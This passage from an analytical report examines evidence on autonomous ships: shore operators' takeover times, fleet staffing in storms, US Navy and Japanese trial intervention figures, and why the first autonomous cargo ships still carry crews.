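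Those averages leave 5 minutes to act, but they rely on memory, and a captain who needs 10 minutes could still run out of time. The same survey also suggests that a handover from software would be harder. In those stressful cases, 27 of 37 captains said the officer's explanation was effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms, and a captain taking over on an empty bridge would have only alarms and displays to rely on.

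Operators on land don't have to walk to the bridge, but taking control still takes time. Christensen and colleagues cite initial experiments on inland vessels in which takeovers could be expected to take more than 20 seconds in simplified scenarios. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) gave 32 people either 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event in a simulator. Some were trained navigators and others played video games, but neither group did better. Participants performed worse when they had less time, supervised three vessels instead of one, or had no decision-support software.

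The participants watched for only 5 or 30 minutes beforehand. The longer wait bored them but made little difference to their performance. This is mildly encouraging, but a real watch lasts for hours, and people in an experiment expect something to happen. Porathe warns in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* that operators may gradually lose their skills and their feel for the ship if mature automation rarely needs help.

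Japan's studies from 2026 are more useful for training than for measuring takeovers. Kato had 16 officers, from third officers to captains, supervise one simulated ship from land and then handle it with communication delays. The officers' ratings supported all the skills proposed for the job. Kato concludes that the operator who decides on evasive manoeuvres may need more than five years at sea. But Kato reports no takeover times and assumed close to the best conditions a ship will meet, with daylight, visibility of at least 10 nautical miles and wind of no more than 5 metres per second.

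Murai (2026), in *Multi-vessel Monitoring*, showed an experienced captain data from four ships at once and tracked the captain's eyes and heartbeat. Where the captain looked depended on how congested the water was, and the captain's mental workload stayed stable. The experiment replayed recorded voyages, so the captain could not take control of any ship. The workload might have been very different if two of the ships had needed steering.

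*Proposed Competency Requirements and Training Curriculum for RO* (Kondo, 2026) turns these results into a draft list of skills. For example, operators must recognise when a display has frozen, because an old picture of a calm sea looks just like a current one. They should also start evasive manoeuvres early, because situations are hard to judge from land.

The Boundaries of Autonomy project studied cases in which a ship's software goes wrong without detecting the error, and whether people on land could detect and diagnose the ship's dangerous departures from its planned path in time. According to the University of York's summary, *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)*, the project "demonstrated and validated" that they could, but the summary gives no detection rates or times. The project's shadow trials with maritime practitioners also raised the concern that operators could be blamed for failures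 over which they had no meaningful influence, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that operators are an effective safeguard.

### Why stopping is harder at sea

A driverless car in trouble can usually brake and stay where it is, though it may block the road. A ship that stops its engine keeps moving for some time and then drifts.

To estimate how fast, set the wind's push on the side of the ship equal to the water's resistance. If the shape factor C is the same above and below the waterline, then

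drift speed ≈ wind speed × √(ρₐAₐ / ρ_w A_w),

where ρₐ and ρ_w are the densities of air and water, and Aₐ and A_w are the side areas above and below the waterline. The hypothetical cargo ship has 3,000 square metres above water. With a draught of 8 metres, it has 1,200 below. It therefore drifts at about 5% of the wind speed, or 2 knots in a gale of 20 metres per second. If the coast is 5 nautical miles downwind, a tug has two and a half hours to reach it. Waves and currents could shorten that.

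Whether a ship can anchor depends on the depth of the water. For example, a ship with 275 metres of chain can anchor in up to 55 metres of water if the chain must be at least five times as long as the water is deep. If a storm requires seven times the depth, the limit falls to 39 metres. The anchor may still drag, and captains told Wróbel and colleagues that this is one of the reasons they are called to the bridge.

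The ship could also hold its position under power, though its thrusters can't hold it side-on to that gale. If the ship is 25 metres wide, turning its bow to the wind reduces the wind force from 720 kilonewtons to 120, which the main propeller can normally counter. This requires a working engine and enough water flowing past the rudder to hold the heading.

| Minimal risk condition | What it needs | What can rule it out |
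|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Power, steering and a reliable position | Engine failure, or more wind than the thrust can counter |
| Anchor | Shallow water, a good seabed and room to swing | Deep water, undersea cables or a busy shipping lane |
| Drift | Open water downwind | A nearby coast, traffic or dangerous waves from the side |
| Head slowly into the waves | Power, steering and open water ahead | Engine failure, slamming or resonance |

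A stopped ship also loses its main defence against rolling, which is to change how often it meets the waves. In the IMO's formula, the encounter period of a ship at zero speed equals the wave period on every heading. If that matches the ship's roll period, turning the ship will not remove the match.

A ship can't rely on one fixed minimal risk condition in the way a car almost can. The software has to choose one according to depth, wind, traffic and what has just failed. Øie and colleagues recommend defining these conditions in advance for every critical failure. That would help, but the combinations of failures and circumstances multiply, as they do in the ODD, and the software must choose when its information may be least reliable.

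### Losing the link to shore

Operators on land can't take over without a connection. The DFFAS+ Consortium plans to switch between several links, including mobile networks and satellites, so that one failure doesn't cut the ship off. But mobile signals fade offshore, leaving only satellites, and heavy rain can weaken their signals. Kato assumed breaks of no more than 2 seconds. A longer break could come while the bridge is empty and the ship depends on the two operators on land.

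Fabricius, Sjöblom and Nilsson staged a sequence of emergencies on an uncrewed river ferry, including a person overboard, a fire, an evacuation and a lost link to the remote operator. Professional rescuers took part, and other people played the passengers and the operator. The team found problems with coordination, communication, situation awareness and physical access. Even a perfect link would not solve the access problem, because it doesn't put anyone aboard to fight a fire.

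The control room can also fail. Øie and colleagues suggest a backup workstation elsewhere and a way to put the whole fleet into a minimal risk condition at once. They also propose that a critical event on one ship should automatically put the others into that condition, so the operator can concentrate on the ship in trouble. This makes sense in a calm sea, but in a gale it could create more emergencies, because the other ships would probably be safer under way.

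### One operator and ten ships

Much of the economic case for shore control depends on one crew watching several ships. In good weather the arithmetic looks favourable. Suppose one operator watches ten ships, and each needs help 2% of the time, independently of the rest. The chance that two or more need help at the same moment is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ − 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹ = 1.6%.

If a storm covers all ten routes and each ship needs help 30% of the time instead of 2%, the chance that at least two ships need the operator at once rises to 85%. On average, three ships need help at any moment, so the operator is overloaded for most of the storm.

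An average over all weather hides this. If storms take up 2% of the year, each ship needs help 2.56% of the time overall. If ships needed help independently at that rate, five or more would need it together about once in 400,000 moments. The true figure is about one in 330, because a storm affects all the ships at once, as fog affected both sensors. A power cut in San Francisco created the same kind of shared demand among driverless cars.

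The available research doesn't rule out one operator supervising several ships, but it gives little support for one supervising ten. As of December 2025, Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration of one operator reliably supervising several vessels in realistic conditions.

### Passing ships to other crews

SEAMLESS, a 26-partner project on automated short-sea and inland shipping, has proposed a way for shore crews to handle ships in difficulty. According to *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, an article from SINTEF, one of the project's Norwegian research partners, the crew normally sees only the most important information from each ship. If a ship has difficulty, the system alerts the crew and rearranges the screens to give a full view of that ship. If several ships have difficulty at once, another shore crew takes over some of them. The partners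 demonstrated fleet monitoring in the Oslofjord in late May 2026.

Sharing operators works well if the trouble is local. The next table extends the ten-ship example to fifty ships and shows how many operators must be free for every ship in need to have one at least 99% of the time.

| Fleet and weather | Ships needing help, on average | Operators required |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ships, calm | 0.2 | 2 |
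| 10 ships, all in a storm | 3 | 7 |
| 50 ships, calm | 1 | 4 |
| 50 ships, 10 of them in a storm | 3.8 | 8 |
| 50 ships, all in a storm | 15 | 23 |

With one operator per ten ships, the larger fleet of fifty has five operators on duty. That is enough in calm weather, but the fleet is three operators short when a storm hits ten of the ships. If the storm hits all fifty, the fleet is 18 operators short and the other crews have no spare capacity. Crews who watch ships in different seas would therefore make better partners than crews in the same region, although they may know less about each other's waters.

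Kondo assigns two people to each ship that needs navigating from land, which would raise the number of operators on duty from 23 to 46. Each post must be staffed 168 hours a week, which takes more than four people working 40 hours each. The 46 operators are still fewer than the 100 officers who would be on watch if all fifty ships had two on the bridge, so shore control could save labour even with enough staff for storms, but far less than a ratio of one operator per ten ships implies.

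Most of those people would have little to do on a calm day. Storms are usually forecast, so a company could call in extra staff. Øie and colleagues recommend keeping an off-duty operator on call, but one extra person won't cover a shortage of 18, and sudden fog leaves little time to call anyone.

The transfer is itself a handover, and the receiving crew starts without knowing the situation. Kondo sensibly reduces this problem by having the operators who already know the troubled ship keep it and immediately pass their other ships to colleagues. But this works only for the first ship in trouble. When a second one needs help, someone unfamiliar with its situation has to take it over.

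Companies are moving towards such fleets gradually. In July 2025, Massterly, which runs a remote operations centre in Norway, received approval to supervise one ship, and by October it had moved to two per operator, according to Crew Mirror's *Massterly Achieves Simultaneous Supervision of Three Ships from Shore*. It has since tried three. The project moves the chief engineer ashore, but MarineLink's *Kongsberg Maritime Gains Approval to Move Chief Engineer Role to Shore* reports that the master and navigator stay aboard during the tests. With a crew aboard, people on land only have to cover the minutes until someone reaches the bridge, so calls from several ships at once are much easier to handle.

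A company can also reduce the demand for help by having each operator watch fewer ships or by keeping the ships out of difficult water. Kondo proposes narrowing each ship's operational design domain as the number of ships per operator rises. For example, a ship with its own operator might be allowed to sail with up to three other vessels nearby, but with none nearby if the operator is watching four ships. The June 2026 draft still leaves the distances blank.

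## What sea trials have measured, and in what weather

Between August 2023 and January 2024, four experimental US Navy ships, the Mariner, Ranger, Seahawk and Sea Hunter, crossed the Pacific and returned, steered mostly by software. They left Southern California, called at ports in Japan and Australia, and covered a combined 46,651 nautical miles, according to U.S. 3rd Fleet's *Integrated Battle Problem 23.2 Concludes as Unmanned Surface Vessels Return to Homeport* (2024). The exercise, Integrated Battle Problem 23.2, was mainly about how such ships could work with the rest of the fleet, but it also produced unusually detailed figures on how often people had to take over from the software.

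Breaking Defense's *Navy tests ‘tactical’ employment of unmanned ships in months-long exercise* (2024) reports that the ships stayed at sea for 25 to 50 days at a time, while staff on land or engineers on nearby destroyers controlled them. A crew aboard watched the software and could stop it. Commander Jeremiah Daley, whose unit ran the ships, spoke of long passages through "benign waters or uncontested waters", which probably means waters free of enemies rather than calm seas. Neither account gives wind speeds or wave heights.

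### Counting the interventions

The crews intervened 157 times, or once every 28 hours. Captain Scot Searles, who managed the Navy's programme for uncrewed vessels, classed 109 of the interventions as unrelated to autonomy. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy pursuing fixes for robo-ships after observing ‘inappropriate’ interactions at sea* (2024), some were faults in communications and command equipment that someone aboard had to fix, and others were "matters of human convenience". Valenti (2024), in *SAS 2024*, gives an example of each: reloading encryption keys, and taking control to go faster or slower than the software would.

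Setting these aside is reasonable if the question is how well the software steers, and a cargo ship has no military encryption to reload. But with no crew aboard, nobody could have fixed the equipment, so some of the 109 matter for whether such ships can sail uncrewed. "Convenience" is also an imprecise label. A captain who slows down because the swell is building might call the reason convenience or concern, and whether the event stays in the figures depends on which word the captain chooses.

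That leaves 48 "interventions of concern", and the published breakdowns disagree. DefenseScoop attributes 17 to sensing, nine to manoeuvring decisions, 11 to machinery and the rest, which would be 11, to weather and other factors. Valenti's *Stormy seas* lists three for weather and three that the Navy couldn't categorise, which leaves five unexplained. It also counts the nine manoeuvring cases among the 17 sensing ones, which raises the number unexplained to 14. The calculations below use DefenseScoop's figures because they add up to 48.

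The hours are also inconsistent. At one intervention every 28 hours, 157 interventions would take about 4,400 hours, which gives a plausible average speed of 10.6 knots. But Searles also said that captains had disabled the vessels 13 times, once every eight days, which implies about 2,500 hours. In January 2024 he gave a rate of one intervention of concern every 42 hours, which implies only about 2,000 hours.

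The lower totals may count only the time when software was in control. That would mean the software steered for a little over half of the 4,400 hours, but this is a guess. DefenseScoop's *Cadre of advanced Navy robo ships transit the Pacific* (2023) quotes Daley as saying that software was in control for "a significant portion of the transit" across the Pacific. The table gives the average time between interventions for both totals.

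| Interventions counted | Number | Over 4,400 hours | Over 2,500 hours | Navy's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 157 | 28 hours | 16 hours | 28 hours |
| All "of concern" | 48 | 3.8 days | 2.2 days | 42 hours |
| Sensing and manoeuvring | 26 | 7 days | 4 days | 4 days |
| Sensing only | 17 | 10.8 days | 6.1 days | – |
| Machinery | 11 | 16.7 days | 9.5 days | 17 days |
| Manoeuvring only | 9 | 20.4 days | 11.6 days | 12 days, "under good weather conditions" |

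Searles put the average for autonomy at once every four days, but at about once every 12 days in good weather, when the ships weren't chasing false contacts. He used the 12-day figure as the measure of the software's reliability and said the Navy was "very pleased".

Valenti rejected this reading because "bad weather counts", and pointed out that the United States has rough oceans on both sides. On that view, the right figure is four days. Valenti added that most industry experts don't expect these systems to work beyond sea state 3 (waves of up to 1.25 metres), far below B ZERO's limit of 6.

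For a ship that has to cross an ocean, Valenti is surely right. The 12-day figure may not even describe good weather. Dividing all 2,500 hours by the nine manoeuvring interventions gives about 12 days. If the Navy calculated the figure that way, it left out the interventions caused by bad weather but kept the bad-weather hours. (Dividing 4,400 hours by all 48 interventions would also give about four days, but then nothing in the breakdown gives 12.) Nine interventions is also a small sample, so from chance alone the true average could be anywhere from about 6 to 25 days.

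Neither figure gives the rate of interventions in bad weather, which matters most here. That rate can be estimated by assuming that all 17 sensing interventions happened in bad weather and that the nine others were spread evenly over the 2,500 hours. If half of those hours were rough, someone had to step in about once every 58 hours of rough weather. If a fifth were rough, it was every 27 hours, and if a twentieth were, it was every 7. A crew could cope with the first rate, but the last means several interventions a day throughout a storm. The published figures don't include the hours spent in each kind of weather, so they are consistent with all three rates.

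### Encounters with other ships

The four ships also had 183 encounters in which the COLREGs applied. Searles said the software handled more than 80% of them as everyone expected. In about half of the others, its response was within the rules but not what a mariner would have predicted. He compared this to a driverless car that brakes hard on a motorway for something other drivers can't see. The remaining 14 responses, about one in 13 encounters, were "inappropriate".

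Searles called those 14 the reason for the deployment, and his examples are more informative than the percentage. In one, another vessel came out of a blind spot caused by a blocked antenna, and the captain thought the software reacted too slowly. Some were failures to return to an assigned area or to a set position relative to another ship.

In another case, rough seas made the ship tend toward a particular heading, and on that heading the sensors reported more and more false contacts. Together, these two problems, which engineers usually study separately, led the software to keep making unnecessary avoidance manoeuvres. Heavy rain had a similar effect, because a wave or a rain cloud could look like a solid object. The Navy was developing two optical systems to deal with this and hoped to have both on ships by the end of 2024.

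Encounters were rare compared with those in coastal waters. Over 4,400 hours, each ship had about one a day, and the published totals don't show how many took place in rain, fog or high waves. If 5% did, that is nine encounters, and software that mishandled a quarter of such encounters would have about an 8% chance of handling all nine correctly.

Over two years that included this exercise, the Navy's prototypes ran for nearly 10,000 hours without a collision, "real or simulated". The rule of three gives an upper bound of about one collision in 3,300 hours, but that bound applies only to software with a crew ready to stop it.

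The intervention rate also depends on the crew, since a nervous captain intervenes more often than a trusting one, even with identical software. Searles said that captains can be over-cautious, and that fewer than half of the 13 occasions when they disabled a vessel were actual concerns. That may be true, but a captain has to decide before the outcome is known. If the rate falls on the next deployment, the cause could be better software, calmer seas or a crew that has become used to the machine.

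### Japan's trials of 2022

Japan had already tested autonomous ships in much busier waters. Its MEGURI2040 programme, which later put four ships into commercial service, held its first trials between January and March 2022. The best known used the Suzaku, a 95-metre container ship that sailed 790 kilometres from Tokyo Bay to Ise Bay and back. About 500 ships a day pass through Tokyo Bay, against about 320 through the Straits of Malacca and Singapore, according to the Nippon Foundation's *5th Demonstration Test of Fully Autonomous Ship Navigation Successfully Completed*.

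The Nippon Foundation's *Targeting 2025 for Fully Autonomous Navigation* (2022) reports that the autonomous system's "operation rate" was 97.4% on the outward voyage and 99.7% on the return. The outward voyage took about 20 hours, so the ship was under manual control for about 31 minutes. If the return took as long, manual control lasted less than 4 minutes.

The significance of the 31 minutes depends on when the crew took over. The ship made 107 avoidance manoeuvres on the way out, or one every 11 minutes. At that rate the crew would have handled about three encounters, but if they took over in the worst of the traffic, they may have handled the few that would have tested the software most. One long spell of manual control would also mean something different from fifteen spells of 2 minutes each. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the percentage alone, and it comes without reasons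 for the switches.

Sources also differ on what the number 107 counts. The Foundation counts 107 vessels and hazardous objects avoided. Satoru Kuwahara, the project director, spoke of 107 manoeuvres, each of which cleared several vessels, and inferred that the Suzaku had avoided 400 to 500 ships. Many of those ships might have passed safely without any manoeuvre. A count of near misses, with how close each one was, would be more informative.

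"Autonomous" didn't always mean that the software acted alone. It proposed manoeuvres through a planning framework called APExS, and *Japan Demonstrates Long Distance Autonomous Ship Operations* (The Maritime Executive, 2022) reports that the computer carries out a manoeuvre after the crew approves it. Approving a good plan takes seconds and leaves the system in control, but if an officer rejected a plan and waited for a better one, that time might also have counted as autonomous. A record of rejected plans would have been at least as useful as the 97.4% figure.

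According to MarineLink, Orca AI, which supplied the ship's system of 18 cameras, trained its software on a year of data from the Suzaku itself, which gave the cameras another advantage. This makes sense for a ship that works one coast, but it means the trial shows how well the cameras work in waters where the software was trained. A year of data from one ship may also include only a few days of thick fog.

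Kuwahara was more careful than the press coverage. He told the Foundation that he never used the word "success" and that he wanted the voyage to expose problems. One problem it exposed was that the connection to shore dropped out for short periods, even though the system switched automatically between satellite and mobile networks. The Foundation's release on the voyage describes the route and traffic but doesn't mention wind, waves or visibility.

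The same programme had tested two other ships a few weeks earlier. The container ship Mikage sailed 270 kilometres along the Sea of Japan coast on 24 and 25 January, and the ferry Sunflower Shiretoko sailed 750 kilometres from Hokkaido to Ibaraki in about 18 hours on 6 and 7 February. Nippon Foundation's *3rd and 4th Demonstration Tests of Fully Autonomous Ship Navigation Successfully Completed* quotes two people on the Mikage's weather. Mitsuyuki Unno of the Foundation says that the ship sailed overnight "through wind and waves", while Makoto Yamaguchi, an executive at Mitsui O.S.K. Lines, a shipping company in the project, says, "We were fortunate to have good weather."

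Both could be sincere. Winter is the rough season in the Sea of Japan, so a moderate sea might seem lucky to a shipping company and impressive to a visitor. Yamaguchi then says he was glad that people could see inside the ship, so he may have been thinking partly of the visit. A wave height would show how rough the sea was.

A short trial can have only calm weather by chance. If the sea is calm on 70% of days, three voyages on separate days will all be calm about a third of the time. This is more likely if managers can wait for a better forecast.

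### Voyages that machinery stopped

The Mayflower Autonomous Ship, a 15-metre research vessel, had nobody aboard to take over. The non-profit ProMare built it with IBM to cross the Atlantic from Plymouth, England, to Plymouth, Massachusetts. The U.S. Coast Guard (2022) reports that the pandemic delayed the first attempt, planned for September 2020, and that a mechanical problem ended the second in June 2021. The ship turned back after three days because a metal coupling in the generator's exhaust had broken.

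It left again in April 2022. Faults in its power equipment diverted it to the Azores and then to Halifax, Nova Scotia, and it reached Massachusetts at the end of June. Neither storms nor other ships caused these stops. With no one aboard, the ship had to go to port for each repair. An engineer aboard could perhaps have patched the exhaust or bypassed an electrical fault in an afternoon.

Judging by the Navy's figures, this was probably not unusual bad luck. If machinery needs a person once every 17 days on average, the chance of a three-week crossing without needing one is e^(−21/17), or 29%. The Mayflower was a different and much smaller vessel, so the figure is only a rough guide. But faults this frequent can make a crewed trial look much better than a crewless one, because a fault that could end a crewless voyage is recorded as just one more intervention when a crew is aboard to deal with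 it.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has since designed a ship, the USX-1 Defiant, to operate for up to a year at sea without human intervention, and left out everything a crew would need. At one machinery problem every 17 days, it would have about 21 in a year, so it needs equipment that fails far less often or enough spares to keep going. The Defiant first sailed in September 2025, with an extended test of its reliability and endurance to follow. DARPA's *System Improvements Testing Underway* (2026) shows the ship at sea off Long Beach in March 2026, during tests of improvements to its autonomy and control software.

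Engines are easier to test than navigation, since an engine can run for weeks while people leave it alone. NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (December 2024) reports that an engine system for future uncrewed ships ran for 720 hours without a break, with no human intervention or maintenance allowed. That is 30 days, much longer than a Pacific crossing. By the rule of three, though, one clean run of 720 hours can't rule out a failure every 240 hours on average. The test also didn't measure how well a ship keeps a lookout.

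### Sailing into a hurricane

In September 2021, the Californian company Saildrone and the US weather and ocean agency NOAA sent an uncrewed 7-metre vessel, SD 1045, into Hurricane Sam, a category 4 storm. The vessel survived winds of more than 190 kilometres an hour and waves of about 15 metres, which count as sea state 9, the top of the scale. It sent back video and measurements from inside the storm.

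This shows that an autonomous vessel can work in extreme weather, but few of the reasons it could do so apply to a cargo ship.

A saildrone is propelled by a rigid wing that acts as a sail, and the company fits a shorter, stronger wing for hurricanes. It has no propulsion engine or fuel tanks to cause problems in high waves, and solar panels charge the batteries for its instruments. The hull is small, closed and weighted to right itself if a wave rolls it over, whereas a container ship would be destroyed.

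The task also leaves a lot of room for error. A measuring craft has no berth to reach and no schedule, and its data are still useful if the wind pushes it 20 miles off course. Drifting is close to normal operation for a saildrone in deep water, whereas it was a poor last resort for the cargo ship near a coast. Other ships keep away from hurricanes, so the saildrone has almost no traffic to avoid. If the sea destroys it, nobody dies and the owner loses one small vessel out of a fleet.

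Its planner therefore faces almost none of the conflict between waves and traffic that limits a cargo ship's choices. SD 1045 provided strong evidence about a hull, a wing and some electronics in extreme weather, but hardly any about collision avoidance there. The company's vessels also work in calmer and busier seas. The American Bureau of Shipping has approved them under its full set of rules for such craft, and its podcast *Setting Course* lists among its key points that human oversight is essential in high-risk operations.

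CHIRP, which publishes confidential reports of maritime safety incidents, describes the capsize of another uncrewed vessel, a survey craft whose operator had extended the mission despite known weather risks. The operations team understood the danger of exceeding the craft's operating limits, but the commercial team didn't, and commercial considerations drove the decision. Better software would not have helped, because the people in charge had taken the craft into weather it wasn't built for.

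### Recent mishaps in naval tests

Naval tests in 2025 had accidents too. Reuters reported in August that an uncrewed boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California, and a second had run into its side, jumped over the deck and landed back in the water. In a separate test a few weeks earlier, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the support boat's captain into the sea. According to Reuters, both accidents involved software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another supplier.

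Neither accident was caused by a storm. It is ordinary for a boat to stall, and for another to be close behind it, but here the second boat didn't avoid the first. Faults like this arise in how two companies' products work together, even though each supplier's own tests may have gone well. A trial in good weather can therefore still be very informative if something breaks during it.

The Navy's tests may have produced better evidence than the public can see. The Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E) completed an early assessment of a Marine Corps vessel in May 2024, and the Marine Corps then ended the rapid programme that was buying it, according to the office's *Long Range Unmanned Surface Vessel (LRUSV)*. The assessment is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether the trouble was weather, machinery or something else. Secrecy makes sense for a weapon, but it biases the public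 record if favourable results are presented at conferences and the rest are withheld.

### What a trial log needs

Most of what these trials lack is fuller records, which would cost little compared with taking a ship to sea. The most useful addition is exposure, meaning the hours spent in each band of wind, wave height, visibility and traffic, with a note of who or what was steering. The log needs to record these conditions together for each hour, because separate totals for fog and high waves don't show how often the ship met both at the same time.

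The log should give a specific reason for each intervention. "Sensing" is too broad, because a false contact in rain and a missed fishing boat call for opposite fixes. The captain's own account should go in the log before anyone categorizes the event, so that a different analyst can recategorize it later.

It is harder to work out what would have happened if the captain had waited. Testers can leave the software running after the takeover and record the orders it would have given, but this works only for the first minute or so, because the captain's turn changes the situation the software is responding to. A simulator can replay the original course instead, but someone has to decide how the other vessel would have behaved. A tanker's officer might have turned away in time, while a fisherman hauling nets might not have noticed the ship.

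Trial logs should also record voyages that didn't take place because of the weather. If a ship waits in port for two days and sails once the weather clears, the trial produces no data on the conditions at sea during those two days, and the final report will usually leave them out.

A made-up trial shows how much difference this makes. Suppose it lasts 2,500 hours and has 26 interventions, which gives the Navy's average of one every four days. The fuller log might look like this:

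| | Fair weather | Rough weather |
|---|---|---|
| Hours with the software steering | 2,200 | 100 |
| Hours with the captain steering | 0 | 200 |
| Interventions | 8 | 18 |
| Interventions that probably prevented a dangerously close pass | 1 | 6 |
| Hours in port, waiting for the weather to improve | 0 | 480 |

In fair weather, someone took over from the software about every 11 days. In rough weather, someone took over every 5 or 6 hours of software control. The software would have come dangerously close to another vessel about once in 17 hours in rough weather, compared with once in 2,200 hours in fair weather. The trial included at least 780 hours of rough weather, and the software steered for 100 of them.

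## Why the first autonomous cargo ships still carry crews

Sea trials last days or months, while ships in commercial service sail the same routes for years. Three Norwegian and four Japanese ships in commercial service now have software that can steer them, but all seven still had people aboard in 2026.

### Yara Birkeland's moving deadline

Yara Birkeland, an 80-metre electric container ship, carries fertiliser from the Yara company's factory at Porsgrunn, in southern Norway, to the deep-sea port of Brevik, 11 nautical miles and about an hour away. Yara announced the ship in 2017 with Kongsberg, the technology company that supplies its control systems. They planned to start with a crew in late 2018, move to remote operation in 2019 and make the ship capable of fully autonomous sailing from 2020.

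For most of a decade, the expected date for sailing the *Yara Birkeland* without a crew has stayed one to three years away. By the spring of 2020, the date for full autonomy had moved to 2022, according to Maritime Business World (2020). The ship entered service in spring 2022 with a crew, and Kongsberg expected a two-year test period to end in certification. About a year and a half later, the project manager told the broadcaster NRK that the goal was driverless operation within two years, according to Maritime Danmark's *Yara Birkeland sejler fortsat med besætning*. Aasen's *Plain sailing for Yara Birkeland*, a feature for Kongsberg, reports that one of the company's managers was aiming for some time in 2025. On the second anniversary of the ship's christening, Yara expected to be close to finishing the trial by early 2026.

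Yara announced a "first fully autonomous voyage" in March 2023, under human supervision. The ship can leave the quay, sail to Brevik and dock while a navigator on the bridge watches. But a year later, tests had not started on the AI system meant to choose the ship's course around other vessels, obstacles and weather. The 2023 voyage was probably closer to following a set route and docking automatically, with a person as lookout, than to full autonomy, in which the ship senses its surroundings, chooses a course and steers itself.

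### Moving the crew ashore one job at a time

The other two Norwegian ships, Marit and Therese, belong to the grocery wholesaler ASKO and carry trailers across the Oslofjord between Moss and Horten. Kongsberg (2020) presented them as "sea drones" in a fully electric transport chain for ASKO, which had about 700 trucks and trailers.

The crews of all three ships have shrunk in steps. Yara Birkeland's crew went from five people to three, with a plan for two. The crew of an ASKO ship went from six to three in a year and a half, according to Ship Technology, and was also due to drop to two. In each case the engineer was next to leave, as the engineer's work could move to the control room in Horten run by Massterly, a joint venture between Kongsberg and the shipping group Wilhelmsen.

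Kongsberg Maritime expected full approval for this move in 2024, but Massterly did not get permission for even one ship until 2025. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that bridge teams were still aboard all three ships when Massterly began supervising them together in February 2026. In 2024, Marine Link's *Autonomous Shipping Company Massterly Opens Operations Center in Norway* had described Massterly as moving from testing to "fully-fledged" autonomous capability.

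In June 2026 the three ships were sailing without a chief engineer aboard, and SINTEF said the next goals were approval to move first the navigator and then the captain ashore. In *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, a July reprint of the same article, Krogness still describes two people on Marit "awaiting final approval". If the navigator and the captain each need a separate approval, the next one may not be final.

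Kongsberg Maritime chose the chief engineer's job as the first to move ashore because it already consists largely of monitoring automatic systems. That is a sensible start, but it leaves the lookout and decisions about traffic until last. Months of successful engine monitoring from land provide little evidence about whether software can replace the person watching for small boats in fog.

### What Japan has certified

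Japan's four ships passed government inspection as autonomous vessels within about four months. Their certificates cover "Level 4 equivalent" navigation, so they apply only within each ship's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its autonomous system is designed to operate.

| Ship | Type and length | Route | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia Dream Seto | Ferry, 65 m | Okayama – Shodoshima | In service from 11 December 2025 |
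| Genbu | Container ship, 135 m | Kobe – Tokyo, with four stops | In service from 30 January 2026 |
| Hokuren Maru No. 2 | Truck and trailer carrier, 174 m | Kushiro – Hitachi | Passed inspection in February or March 2026 |
| Mikage | Container ship, 97 m | Kobe – Nagoya | Passed inspection on 25 March 2026 |

The Maritime Executive's *Japan Certifies Its First RoRo with Autonomous Navigation* (2026) gives 9 February as the date for the Hokuren Maru No. 2, but The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) gives March.

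Genbu is the only one of the four ships built for autonomy. The Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* describes the others as existing ships with new systems added. Genbu can berth and leave the quay automatically, and staff on land can monitor its engines. ClassNK, the Japanese classification society, which certifies ships for owners, insurers and lenders, gave it the notation AUTO-Nav2(All). The bridge systems navigate from berth to berth while the crew monitors them and can take control (Riviera, 2026).

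The crews of the four ships supervise the software, do the lookout tasks it can't, and handle maintenance and emergencies. *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation* describes the ships as approved to carry passengers and cargo "without any human pilots under certain conditions", which a reader could easily misread as meaning that the bridge is empty.

The Hokuren Maru No. 2 should supply the most useful evidence about fog. The Maritime Executive reports that the ship's autonomous system ran for an average of 96% of the time in its first tests, in October 2023. The remaining 4% amounts to nearly an hour a day. As with the 2022 trials, the percentage was published without details of the weather or the reasons for the switches to manual control.

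Carrying a crew is part of the plan for these ships. The Nippon Foundation says Genbu is meant to reduce the crew's workload as far as possible, and it wants autonomous navigation to account for half of domestic shipping by 2040. The Maritime Executive gives the same target as 50% "unmanned operation", which is far more ambitious, because a ship can navigate autonomously with a full crew.

### A fire drill with six people

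Genbu sails with eight or nine people, and the project expects automation to reduce that to six. *Engine Room Fire Drill Under Reduced Onboard Crewing* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a test of whether six people can deal with an engine room fire. The test took place on 29 October 2025 with the ship at a quay in Tokuyama.

The crew had to confirm the fire, close the openings that feed it air and flood the engine room with carbon dioxide. The gas can kill people, so the master has to account for everyone before releasing it. The target was 10 minutes. After two ordinary runs, the organisers added a complication in which the first engineer was injured and out of contact.

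| Minutes and seconds after the alarm | First run | Second run | With an injured engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to fire stations | 2:41 | 2:12 | 3:31 |
| Air dampers reported closed | 5:07 | 4:52 | 10:06 |
| Roll call | 6:02 | 6:08 | None |
| Order to release the gas | 6:07 | 6:15 | None |
| Release reported | 7:27 | 7:28 | 11:32 |

Six people could fight the fire with two and a half minutes to spare, but they missed the target time by a minute and a half when they also had to find and move a casualty. More seriously, they released the gas without a roll call or a clear order, which could have killed someone in a real fire.

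Sakurai warns that the results apply only to the conditions of the drill, which were easy because the ship wasn't moving and had no traffic to avoid. All three runs used six people, so the drill can't show how much better the usual eight or nine would have done. Sakurai suggests equipment that physically prevents mistakes, because procedures that rely on people's attention may fail when several things go wrong at once.

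An empty ship would avoid part of this problem, since it could release the gas without searching for anyone. A ship with a crew of two or three would still need that search, and if one of them became a casualty, hardly anyone would be left to carry out the rescue and fight the fire. Cutting a crew in steps may therefore make some emergencies harder to handle until no one is left aboard.

### Is bad weather to blame?

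Fog and waves affect sensors and steering, but the public record doesn't show that they are the reason these ships still carry crews. Yara, Kongsberg and SINTEF don't name bad weather as a cause in their accounts of the Norwegian delays, and Yara Birkeland and the ASKO ships make short inshore crossings.

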